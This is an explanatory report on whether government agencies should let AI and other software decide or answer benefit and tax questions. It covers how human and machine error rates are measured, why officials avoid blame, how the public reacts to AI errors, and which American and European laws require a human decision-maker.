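# Government caution about AI decisions and answers, and whether removing the human makes errors worse

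## How agencies decide and answer, and what counts as an error

Government agencies decide huge numbers of individual cases, such as who gets unemployment pay, who qualifies for a disability benefit, and who has to pay money back. They also answer people's questions about which rules apply to them, by telephone and increasingly by chatbot. Officials used to do nearly all of this work. Software, including AI systems that write fluent answers and draft decisions, can now do much of it, but agencies usually keep an official in the process to guard against mistakes.

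Officials misread rules and miss facts too, so judging whether removing the human makes errors worse requires comparing the AI's error rate with that of the officials who do the same task now. The officials' rate is the human baseline, and for some tasks nobody knows it. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI in American benefits agencies, found no comprehensive system for checking whether state unemployment helplines give correct answers.

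### One claim, one question

American unemployment insurance pays people who lose a job through no fault of their own, and the states run it under federal rules. A worker files a claim and explains how the job ended. An official called an adjudicator then checks whether the worker earned enough during a set earlier period (the "base period") and whether the reason for leaving qualifies. The agency also asks the employer, who may reply that the worker quit or deserved to be fired. If the two accounts match, as in an ordinary layoff, the first payment arrives in two or three weeks. If they conflict, the adjudicator asks both sides more questions, and this fact-finding can take weeks by itself. The adjudicator then issues a determination, the official decision on that person's case. Either side can appeal it to an administrative law judge, who holds a hearing.

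Much depends on the fact-finding. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claimant who quit and mentions in passing some worries about staffing and safety at work, which may or may not be a legally good reason for quitting. The adjudicator has to ask the right follow-up question, and many adjudicators in Colorado keep private spreadsheets of old questions to copy from.

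Agencies can use software at nearly every step. A chatbot can explain the rules before the worker files. A simple program can copy the employer's reply from one database into another, or flag a mismatch between the form and the agency's records. During fact-finding, an AI system can suggest topics and draft questions for the adjudicator to edit. Magesh and colleagues built and tested such a system in Colorado. Later, software can sort claims into those to pay and those to hold, issue the determination itself, or recommend an outcome to the person hearing the appeal.

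Answering a tax question takes fewer steps. Someone calls the helpline to ask, say, whether a scholarship counts as income. An employee asks about the caller's circumstances, looks up the rule and gives an answer, which the caller then uses to fill in a tax return. In 1989 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tested two programs to help its phone staff. One replaced their paper reference books, and the other led them through the questions to ask each caller. A chatbot replaces the employee. This makes it an answering system, which tells people what the rules are but makes no decisions.

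Because a chatbot's answer is not a determination, nobody loses a benefit the moment it gets a rule wrong, but there is also nothing to appeal. American courts, as Ho and colleagues explain, generally refuse to hold the government to bad advice from its own staff. A person who doesn't apply because an agency wrongly discouraged them goes without the benefit. Answering also becomes harder to distinguish from deciding when a chatbot responds to personal details. When Ho and colleagues tested state unemployment chatbots, some AI-written replies were along the lines of "you do not meet the monetary eligibility requirements". Legally, such a reply is guidance, but a claimant who believes it may never file, and then the agency's records contain no refusal for anyone to check.

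### What kind of software

Rule-based automation applies fixed rules that people wrote. Michigan's MiDAS system, which the state introduced in 2013, ran unemployment claims through what a federal appeals court called "logic trees" and flagged people for suspected fraud. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely something is in a new case, based on past cases. Wisconsin's unemployment agency used a model trained on old claims to give stalled claims a "confidence score" for approval. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes answers or drafts decisions. Nevada has contracted with Google for one that reads the transcript and documents from an appeal hearing and recommends a result.

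Rule-based programs, risk scores and language models go wrong in different ways. A mistaken rule produces the same error every time its conditions are met, and a programmer can find the faulty line. A risk score will misjudge some cases even when it works as intended, because some cases that resemble past fraud are not fraudulent. Language models fail in odder ways. In the test by Ho and colleagues, Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant who earned $3,000 in the best quarter needed one and a half times that amount, but then concluded that $7,000 was too little.

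So we can learn rather little about language models from evidence about MiDAS, even though the term "AI" is used for both. Ho and colleagues discuss MiDAS under the heading of AI fraud detection, although it used logic trees. Descriptions of the Canadian tax agency's chatbot are similarly confusing. In October 2025, CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) described the chatbot, Charlie, as rule-based. That same week, the agency told a parliamentary committee that its generative chatbot would soon draw on more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000 (Canada Revenue Agency, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)*, 2025). Readers can't interpret an accuracy figure for "the chatbot" without knowing whether it refers to a rule-based or a generative one.

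### Two errors inside one rate

An agency makes a wrongful denial when it refuses or takes away something a claimant is entitled to, and a wrongful grant when it gives someone a benefit they have no right to. The usual error rate is the total number of both errors divided by the number of determinations.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a benefit and 600 of them are entitled to it. One agency wrongly refuses 90 people and wrongly pays 10, while another wrongly refuses 10 and wrongly pays 90. Both have an error rate of 10%, but the first leaves 80 more entitled people without money they may need for rent. An agency that replaced officials with software could move from one pattern to the other without changing its overall error rate.

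An error rate also depends on its denominator. The harsher of the two agencies issues 480 refusals, of which 90 are wrong, so about 19% of its refusals are wrongful. The same 90 errors affect 15% of the people who were entitled. Reports often give one of these percentages where a reader expects the other.

American unemployment insurance has this split in its official figures. The figure that gets the most attention is the improper payment rate, which the US Department of Labor defines in *UI Payment Integrity* as overpayments plus underpayments. By that measure the programme did tolerably in the 2025 fiscal year, with payment accuracy of 85.1% on $37.7 billion of spending, according to the federal page on the *Employment & Training Administration*. The rate leaves out workers who were wrongly denied all benefits, because they received no payment. A separate survey of denials covers them.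 *Workers Denied* (O’Rourke, 2025), a National Employment Law Project brief that relies on the federal data, reports that between 9% and 19% of all denials over the past ten years were improper. The survey puts no dollar value on these denials, but a 1998 pilot study guessed that they amounted to something over 3% of all regular state benefits.

Also, an "error" may not mean a wrong result. In 2023 the state investigators who carry out the denials survey found errors in 97% of California's denials for insufficient earnings, but 26% of those denials were improper. In most of the rest, the state had skipped a required second check of the worker's more recent wages or done it incorrectly, and the worker would have failed that test too. The 26% wrongful denial rate is still high, at more than twice the national 11%.

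Researchers also get this wrong. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of food stamp denials in the US are incorrect. Ho and colleagues, an overlapping team, give 45% for 2023 and explain that the federal measure covers both inaccurate decisions and procedurally faulty ones, such as denials without adequate notice. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the households turned away were entitled to food stamps.

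### How anyone finds out

The most thorough method is to have experts decide a sample of cases again. According to the US Department of Labor's *Attachment B-5*, state agencies draw random samples of denied unemployment claims every week, with separate samples for denials based on earnings, the reason for leaving the job, and continuing conditions such as looking for work. For each case, investigators interview people again and collect new records, so they can catch mistakes that the original file didn't show.

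This is the best evidence available on officials' errors, but it has limits. The states conduct these investigations themselves, according to the department's *Unemployment Insurance Performance Management*, so each agency is checking its own decisions. Investigators look only at the original ground for refusal, so a worker found to have been wrongly refused over earnings might still have been ineligible on another ground. State samples are also small. O'Rourke's figure of 35% for improper earnings denials in Georgia comes from 146 cases, which leaves a margin of error of roughly eight points either way.

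In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in earnings denials. A more careful official using the same records would presumably have refused the same people, and so would a language model, unless someone asked for the payslips.

The Labor Department also runs a cheaper audit that grades a sample of each state's determinations out of 100. It deducts points for thin fact-gathering, misapplied law and poor written reasons, and any determination scoring under 95 fails. A correct denial can fail because its explanation is badly written, so the failure rate is not a count of wrong outcomes, though the audit may still be a good way to run an agency.

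Auditors can test a helpline by calling with questions whose answers they already know, without telling staff which calls are tests. The method's weak point is the choice of questions. Congress's auditors began testing the IRS helpline this way in the 1970s. The IRS kept objecting to their methods and set up its own test-call system in 1988. The auditors admitted that "no one knows what constitutes a representative set" of questions. Test callers also can't easily ask about a real person's account. The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) used test calls for general questions but had to use recorded conversations for account-specific ones.

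Scoring rules also differ enough to make comparisons misleading. The IRS auditors' 1987 figure combined incomplete answers with wrong ones. Ho and colleagues, in their test of 26 state chatbots, counted a reply as helpful even if it only linked to a page with the answer. A chatbot scored by the second rule could easily outscore a human scored by the first, even if it helped the caller less.

Appeals produce the most quoted numbers and probably the most misleading ones. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England and Wales. For decisions made from 2021 to 2025, DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) reports that tribunals overturned 65% of the initial decisions that reached a hearing. But claimants appealed only 7% of initial decisions, and tribunals overturned 3% of the total, so the 65%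 figure does not mean that officials got two in three cases wrong.

But 3% isn't the error rate either, because it leaves out people who gave up or never realised they had a case. It also leaves out the 19% of appeals in which DWP changed its decision before the hearing, and the awards it changed at the compulsory internal review before appeal. Nearly all wrongful grants are missing too, since few people appeal against money they have received. (American unemployment insurance is a partial exception, because the employer can appeal.) Some reversals don't involve a mistake at all. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*, the government points out that claimants may bring new evidence or speak for themselves at the hearing, so the tribunal may be deciding on facts that the first official never had.

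The remaining approach is to give the same case to several officials and see whether they agree. Magesh and colleagues use the phrase "benefits roulette" for systems in which the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. The rate of disagreement can be used to calculate a minimum error rate. If two officials disagree on 18% of yes-or-no cases that have only one right answer, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 9%. It could be much higher, because officials who learned the same misreading of the rule in the same training course can agree on a wrong answer.

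This weakness matters more for AI than for people, because agencies often test a model by checking whether it agrees with past decisions. Wisconsin compared its model's predictions with decisions officials had made by hand and counted each mismatch as an error. The head of the state's unemployment division later said that the system had learned from four million old claims and "made no mistakes". Ho and colleagues write that it remains unclear what this means. On such a test, a model that copied all the officials' mistakes would get a perfect score, and correcting any of them would lower its score.

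### Where the person stands

A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect. Nevada officials say a person reviews every recommendation from the state's appeals tool. A human on the loop monitors the system and can step in, without approving each case. Nevada also plans some monitoring, with a committee checking the tool weekly during fine-tuning and quarterly after launch. When the human is out of the loop, outputs take effect without approval or monitoring. In Michigan, MiDAS issued most of its fraud findings without human review.

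A single system can combine these. Wisconsin's model could only release a stalled claim for payment on its own or leave it for an official. Officials therefore made every refusal but took no part in the model's approvals, so the only error the model could make alone was to approve a claim wrongly. State auditors later found that the agency had no proper procedure for monitoring the model's accuracy after the initial tests, which suggests that nobody was on the loop for the approvals either.

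Staff may also check a program's work more or less than their agency intends. Connecticut bought a program to prepare food-stamp renewals and told staff they didn't need to verify the cases it cleared. Many of them apparently distrusted it and redid the work, and the average time to a decision went up. People worry more about staff checking too little. A former deputy director at the Labor Department, commenting on Nevada's plans, was uneasy about staff who receive a recommendation, face a backlog and only have to tick a box.

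Agencies sometimes describe a right of appeal as human oversight, but it is much weaker than having a person approve each decision. An approver sees every case, including those of people who would never complain, and can stop a wrongful denial before payments end. A judge sees only the claimants who understood the letter, met the deadline and kept going, and sees them late. In the spring of 2026, the average British benefits appeal was 37 weeks old by the time the tribunal disposed of it, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). If appeal is the only human review, most people the system judges never have their case seen by a person.

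## Why agencies hesitate to use AI

Many government AI projects start as trials and never become part of an agency's normal work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, analysed 200 uses of AI in government. Its chapter *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* (2025) lists five barriers common to all areas of government: scarce skills, poor or inaccessible data, a lack of practical guidance, trouble showing results, and risk aversion. The OECD uses "risk aversion" loosely, to mean a culture in which "failure should be avoided at all costs". Strictly, the term means preferring a more certain outcome to a gamble with a better average.

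Nobody has a solid count of the stalled projects. In a European Commission database of nearly 1,500 cases, 58% had not got beyond planning, development or a pilot. In a database for Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% were already in use, but its researchers relied on public information, which may miss projects that haven't launched. Most of the OECD's examples had also moved past small pilots, partly because the OECD tended to pick ones that had. Most of those in use had not spread beyond the office or process where they began.

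AI pilots can stall for reasons other than fear. Tax authorities told the OECD that small pilots are cheap and easy, but costs can climb steeply once they extend a system to the whole organisation. Some pilots also should end, since by one estimate more than 80% of AI projects fail.

The OECD's evidence on fear itself is weaker, consisting mostly of conversations with officials, earlier reports and surveys, some of them by companies that sell AI services. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, 63% of public-sector leaders expected generative AI to erode trust in national and global institutions. The OECD also describes agencies over-correcting after press reports of government chatbots that gave out misinformation or were hacked. It criticises governments for often treating most AI projects as high-risk, whatever the task, so a tool that sorts the post may need much the same approvals as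 one that stops pension payments. The mood may be changing. In a Google study cited by the OECD, American public-sector IT leaders had become less worried about privacy and security.

### Who gets the blame

Blame avoidance means choosing the option that exposes an official to the least blame, whatever its expected results. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. These habits also affect the people who run agencies. Nielsen and Moynihan, whose research The Mandarin describes in *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*, found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible only when it showed poor performance, so a manager who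 halves an error rate shouldn't expect much credit.

Researchers usually define blame as the perception that a harm was avoidable and that a particular person was responsible for it. When a machine wrongly denies a claim, people are likely to perceive both. If officials wrongly refuse 90 of every 1,000 claimants and a model would wrongly refuse 60, using the model spares 30 people, but none of them knows it. The 60 people it wrongly refuses can point to the model, and a journalist who investigates will find a contract, a launch date and a manager's signature. Officials might have refused many of the same people, but that is hard to prove.

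The 90 human errors have no such paper trail. They come from dozens of adjudicators on different days, and nobody decided that there should be 90. Similarly, queues grow because of vacancies, budget cuts or a recession, and a claimant who waits five months can't easily name the person who caused the wait.

Hood's *The Blame Game* discusses the common complaint that nobody in government accepts responsibility for mistakes of omission or commission. Leaving an error-prone human process in place is an omission, and omissions are easier to overlook. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in advance from reacting to it afterward. Deciding not to deploy an AI system is a way of avoiding blame in advance. Such decisions are hard to study because public inquiries don't examine chatbots that agencies never launched.

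Showing that a failure was unlikely may not protect anyone from blame either. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that the blame people assigned after a terrorist attack depended on how severe and upsetting it was, but very little on how likely it had been. A refused benefit is very different from a terrorist attack, but if people judge the two in a similar way, "this happens once in ten thousand cases" is a poor defence for an official facing a family that lost its home.

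Blame avoidance can also push officials towards using a machine, because they can shift some of the blame to it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) cites research by Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely. Albright attributes this to judges expecting the recommendation to take part of the blame if the decision turns out badly.

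An agency can also shift blame to its own staff. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but told critics that it was merely a "second opinion" for staff to review. The agency can then credit the algorithm for good results and blame the caseworker who signed for bad ones. Fear of blame therefore better explains why agencies avoid machines that decide alone than why they would avoid AI altogether.

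### How the public reacts

This caution assumes that the public would blame an agency more for a machine's mistake. Ozer and colleagues tested that assumption by giving Americans a story in which a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone, and in others the judge follows or overrules an algorithm's recommendation of probation or prison.

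Using the algorithm did not reduce the blame placed on the judge. In the first two samples (about 2,800 people in total), respondents blamed a judge who had used it more than one who had decided alone. The difference was 9% of the blame scale when the judge followed the algorithm and 6% when the judge overruled it. These effects are small (between 0.16 and 0.28 standard deviations across all versions of the story), and advice from a human probation officer had much the same effect. In a third sample of 1,423 people, the differences were in the same direction but too small to rule out chance.

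Respondents who blamed the judge for following the algorithm tended to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, though Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of their analysis is fragile. In every version of the story, a judge made the final decision and the mistake was to release someone, which is quite different from software refusing benefits by itself.

Two experiments about public agencies are more directly relevant, but their results conflict. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by staff. They assigned more responsibility when the agency had built the algorithm itself, which gives a manager worried about blame a reason to buy one instead. *The effects of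 artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information* (Tao, Wan and Wen, 2025) found that 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed the government less for an administrative error when AI had made it or helped to make it. The experiments covered different countries and different kinds of error, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

None of these experiments found a large extra penalty for using AI, which suggests that officials may overestimate how much blame a single machine error would bring them. But the experiments measured reactions to one short scenario. An agency has to worry about months of headlines covering thousands of cases, and no survey has tested how people would react to that.

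Agencies also have to worry about each other's failures. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and found that people generalise more broadly from a failure of government AI than from a human failure. The conference abstract *Artificial Intelligence in the Government* attributes this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are. They are partly right, since two copies of one model share their faults in a way that two clerks don't. But if the public also judges language models by the failure of an old rule-based program, one agency's botched launch can reduce trust in other agencies' AI.

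People seem more willing to accept government use of AI when a person stays involved. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, Starke and Lünich found in a 2020 experiment that Germans considered AI decisions in public administration less legitimate than human ones. They objected less when AI supported officials, but consistently rejected AI that decided alone. Reassuring people works less well, as general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in a 2023 Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues. People's existing views of government, AI and privacy predicted trust better.

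Letting claimants appeal to a human does little to change people's view of AI either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of AI in welfare decisions. When researchers told some participants that claimants could appeal to a human administrator, trust rose slightly, but the participants' basic view of the AI hardly changed. In the British part of the study, people who received benefits and people who didn't misjudged each other's views, even when they could earn a bonus for guessing well. Those who didn't receive benefits were especially likely to misjudge. Officials who rely on their own sense of what claimants will accept could easily be wrong.

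An agency may therefore have good reason to keep a human in the loop simply because the public wants one. None of these surveys measured whether that person catches any errors.

### When distrust is a mistake

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human judge over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, attribute it to several causes. People like to stay in control, and some are repelled by the idea of a machine judging a person. They believe human experts have special knowledge, and often don't understand why algorithms do well. They also react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a human one. Civil servants are prone to this aversion too, and the OECD notes that it often begins after people see an AI system make mistakes.

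Judging AI mistakes more harshly than human ones can lead to more errors. A supervisor may stop using an AI tool after it misreads a wage record, but would correct a trainee who made the same mistake and keep them on. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the staff are wrong in 10%, dropping the tool doubles the errors.

On the other hand, one strange mistake can be evidence of wider problems. After the Florida chatbot's arithmetic mistake, a sensible manager would wonder what else it was getting wrong. A person who failed at that sum would probably fail at much of the job, but a language model might not, because its abilities aren't as closely linked as a person's. The agency would have to test the chatbot on many cases to find out.

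Sunstein and Gaffe treat aversion to algorithms as an apparent mistake where the algorithm does better than people, and as sensible where people do better. Where nobody knows which does better, the aversion could be either. Most agencies considering a language model for benefit decisions presumably don't know which does better, since many don't know their own officials' error rate, let alone the model's.

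Many of the famous successes of algorithms are in prediction or diagnosis, such as whether a defendant will flee or a patient has heart disease, where later events or medical tests can show who was right. These successes don't settle the matter for agencies, which also have to decide questions that no later event can answer, such as whether a worker had a good legal reason to quit. Sunstein and Gaffe themselves caution that the considerations for language models may differ.

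Lack of evidence is a fair reason for an agency to hesitate only if the agency is trying to gather some. Without putting any claimant's money at risk, it could ask experts to decide a few hundred closed cases again, then score both its officials and the model against the experts' answers.

### Skills, data and yardsticks

Some of the hesitation arises because few public servants know much about AI, and has little to do with fear or distrust. The OECD chapter cites Britain's National Audit Office, which found that 70% of government bodies saw skills as a barrier. It also cites a 2024 union survey of 2,000 Australian public servants, in which 92% said they had received no training in using AI. Contractors can fill the gap, but they can cost three to four times as much per person. An agency with no experts of its own will also struggle to tell whether what it has bought works.

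Governments have a lot of data, but much of it is on paper, in incompatible formats, or held by another agency that takes months to approve a request. These problems can be a good reason to delay using AI, as Georgia's faulty wage records suggest.

Agencies also lack an agreed way to tell whether an AI project has succeeded. According to government figures cited by the OECD, only 8% of AI projects in the UK show measurable benefits and 16% show forecast costs. In the Deloitte survey, 78% of government leaders said they were struggling to measure the effects of generative AI.

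Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 British policymakers, practitioners and charity-sector staff in the summer of 2025 for *Fault Lines* (2026). The interviewees had no common language for error rates, repeated work or backlogs, and said that councils rarely discussed them. Savings from AI tend to appear as hours of staff time, which a finance director can't take out of a budget. "Return on investment is really hard to prove," one interviewee said.

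Without numbers, enthusiasts are as unchecked as sceptics. Lyu and colleagues write that councils buy AI tools out of anxiety about being left behind, without rigorously weighing the costs and benefits, which doesn't fit the usual picture of timid government. They cite the Local Government Association, which reported in 2025 that 95% of UK councils were using or exploring generative AI. Another of the association's exercises that year found that only 3% of the councils that responded had completely banned such tools from their devices.

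Agencies become reluctant when AI gets close to making a decision. One interviewee's organisation did not believe "at the moment" that AI should make decisions affecting benefit payments or claims. Another described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary "called out something completely different". If she hadn't read it, the client might have ended up with the wrong care plan. A team would understandably remember a story like this, but it is weak evidence about error rates, because nobody counted the accurate summaries or the bad ones that tired social workers write without AI.

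Older scandals also make officials cautious. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money that many of them didn't owe, and Michigan's MiDAS accused thousands of people of fraud. Bhardwaj, in *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, describes a case in the Netherlands where a risk score flagged families as likely benefit cheats and automated processes then ordered them to repay, which ruined innocent households. Bhardwaj also warns about "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that language models produce, but the Dutch harm came from acting on the scores automatically, a mistake an agency could make with any kind of software.

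Holding back on AI has side effects too. When an employer offers no approved tool, some staff secretly use public chatbots, and Lyu and colleagues heard of people pasting sensitive case notes and children's data into them. One council's network traffic showed well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. "The biggest risk for me is inertia," said a consultant who works on education. Lyu and colleagues recruited people directly involved with AI in public services, through professional networks and personal referrals, so some impatience was to be expected.

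### Citizens can't go elsewhere

A customer who keeps getting wrong answers from a bank's chatbot can switch banks, but a laid-off worker in Nevada can turn only to the state's unemployment agency, and still has to pay rent if it wrongly refuses the claim. Although the OECD complains about risk aversion, it says that government caution "isn't merely organisational inertia" and attributes it to a unique responsibility to citizens.

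The lack of alternatives also removes a warning signal. A shop with a bad product loses sales, but an agency with a bad chatbot may see fewer claims and shorter queues because some of the people it misinforms never apply, which can look like success. Agencies therefore have to test carefully before launch to catch some of the problems that a business would discover by losing customers to competitors. Bhardwaj adds that it may be unclear who is responsible when a system gets a case wrong, and someone with no alternative to the agency needs to know that more than a bank customer does.

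These are good reasons to test thoroughly and expand slowly. They are weaker reasons to leave the decisions with officials, because claimants have no alternative to a slow or careless human-run agency either. Someone in Britain whose benefits appeal has taken months can't move it to a faster tribunal. The OECD counts inaction among the risks of AI in government, along with privacy breaches and errors at scale. If people with no alternative are entitled to proof that a system works, they are entitled to it for the present system too. Yet an agency that wants to hire a hundred more adjudicators doesn't normally have to show how often its current ones are wrong.

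## When the law requires a human decision

An agency may keep a person in the process because a law requires it or because the agency prefers it. The agency can drop its own preference, but only a legislature, a court or a higher authority can release it from a legal duty. The main American and European rules seldom require a person to approve every determination. More often they require someone to supervise the system, or to review a case again if the claimant objects. Yet a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

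### The American constitutional test

A man named Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968. Four years later he filled in a questionnaire about his health, and the state agency, after reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, decided that he was no longer disabled. He could respond in writing before the payments stopped, but could get a hearing before a judge only after they stopped. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing first.

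He lost. Writing for the Supreme Court, Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, listed three factors for deciding how much procedure the government owes someone before it takes a benefit away:

1. The private interest at stake.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

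Under the second factor, a high error rate doesn't justify a safeguard unless the safeguard would lower it. Suppose software wrongly stops payments to 50 of every 1,000 recipients. A reviewer who would catch 40 of those mistakes would help a lot, but if the reviewer would catch only two, the review would help little and the agency should look for a different safeguard, such as interviewing people or checking wage records. If the reviewer also stops some payments that the software had correctly continued, those new errors count against the review.

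Powell wrote that courts should judge the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so one absurd mistake by a language model wouldn't be decisive. He also considered cost, because welfare budgets are limited and money spent on protecting people who probably aren't entitled "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". An agency could make the same argument against having an official check every approval while other claimants wait.

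The Court applied this test without knowing the error rate. The parties offered reversal rates from 58.6% of the appealed decisions to 3.3% overall, a gap much like the one for Britain's Personal Independence Payment. Powell considered such figures relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. The Court relied more on the type of evidence. Disability decisions mostly depended on written medical reports, whereas welfare decisions, for which *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had required a hearing before an agency cut off payments, often depended on whether a witness was believable. By the same reasoning, an agency could more easily defend software that adds up wages than software that judges why a worker quit.

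Powell also assumed that disabled workers could usually bear the wait better than welfare recipients, although a final decision took more than a year. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the assumption speculative. After Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on the family's home, and he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

All the decision-makers in the case were human, but the three factors don't require a human to decide. An agency that let software decide alone could in principle satisfy them if it also gave people clear reasons, a chance to respond and a prompt hearing. Powell gave "substantial weight" to administrators' good-faith belief that their procedures were fair, but an agency that had never tested its software would have little basis for that belief.

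### Oversight of federal AI

Federal agencies must also follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House memo known as M-25-21, which sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. AI that plays this part in deciding benefit claims, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud or imposing benefit penalties is presumed to be high-impact.

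Before launching such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases". The memo doesn't define "suitable" or require a person to approve each output. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and appeal "when appropriate", but the agency can use its existing appeals process for that.

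The impact assessment may do more to prevent errors than the oversight duty. It requires the agency to compare the AI's expected benefits with its existing processes, and to consider the effects of both using and not using AI. This comes close to requiring a comparison with the human baseline. However, the agency can support its case with "qualitative analysis", so it may never measure the error rate of either the AI or the existing process.

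The memo also has large gaps. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", though the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt under certain conditions. Rule-based automation is exempt too, so the memo probably wouldn't cover a federal version of Michigan's MiDAS. The memo doesn't bind the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food stamps. It creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't use it to demand a reviewer.

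Agencies can argue about what counts as "a principal basis". In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, accuses the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of using the phrase to keep immigration-enforcement tools out of the high-impact category. Froude writes that DHS justifies this by pointing out that a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. One of these tools is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. In its inventory, DHS writes that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to ...". Froude objects that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

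The memo partly supports Froude. AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so having a reviewer doesn't determine the classification. An output also needs only to be "a" principal basis for a decision, not "the" principal basis, so it can qualify even if an official's judgement matters too. But DHS gets some support from a footnote, which states that AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the decision. The tower is also an imperfect example, because the reason DHS gave concerns what the AI does, not who checks it.

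A benefits agency could try a similar argument about a language model that drafts refusals for officials to sign. If the argument worked, the agency would no longer have to test the model before launch, because an official signs each refusal. The official would then replace the other safeguards, even if those would have caught more errors.

### Food stamps

Food stamps, or the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), are a clearer case of a legal requirement. The federal regulation *Program administration and personnel requirements* (eCFR, current as of July 2026) requires state employees hired under a merit system to interview applicants. Volunteers and other outsiders may not conduct these interviews or certify anyone as eligible, with exceptions for disaster victims, rural Alaska and some households that receive another federal benefit. The Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees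 the programme, traces this rule to an act of Congress. It also allows only merit staff to set benefit levels or make any change to a case that may affect eligibility.

The regulation dates from 1978 and concerns which people may do the work. Its text on certification doesn't mention software. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) applies the rule to software. States must notify the agency of a major change involving rule-based bots, but need its approval before using AI. To get approval, a state has to explain how it would reduce bias, monitor accuracy and audit the AI's individual actions if someone appeals.

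States already automate a good deal within these limits. In Georgia, a bot fills in renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a state worker must recertify the household. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes a household's periodic report by itself if nothing has changed. In Texas, if official death records perfectly match the details of a recipient who lives alone, a bot updates the case and sends a notice of adverse action. An official would have little to weigh in such a case, but a person wrongly listed as dead would get the notice too.

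The staffing rule may soon loosen. In its memo *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the Food and Nutrition Service said it was reviewing the rule and invited states to propose trials in which people outside the merit system certify households. That could let contractors make determinations, but the memo doesn't mention AI.

### When a score becomes a decision

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts full automation more broadly. Article 22 gives people a right not to face decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Contracts and explicit consent can be exceptions, but the important exception for public agencies is automation that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A parliament can therefore let a benefits agency automate its decisions. Without such a law,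 the agency needs a person in the process, and European data protection authorities require that person to have the authority and competence to change the result, rather than just sign it.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, had given a loan applicant a poor score, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender might not know how the score worked, and the company that did know would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision.

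The case involved a private lender, but a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow could raise the same problem for a public agency. The agency would have to examine how its caseworkers use the score, and no percentage defines "strongly". Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who consider the legal line between automated and human decisions too simple. They argue that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, can distort decisions that people formally control. The SCHUFA ruling deals with part of that problem, but a court can't easily tell whether a caseworker who agreed with a score deferred to it or reached the same conclusion independently.

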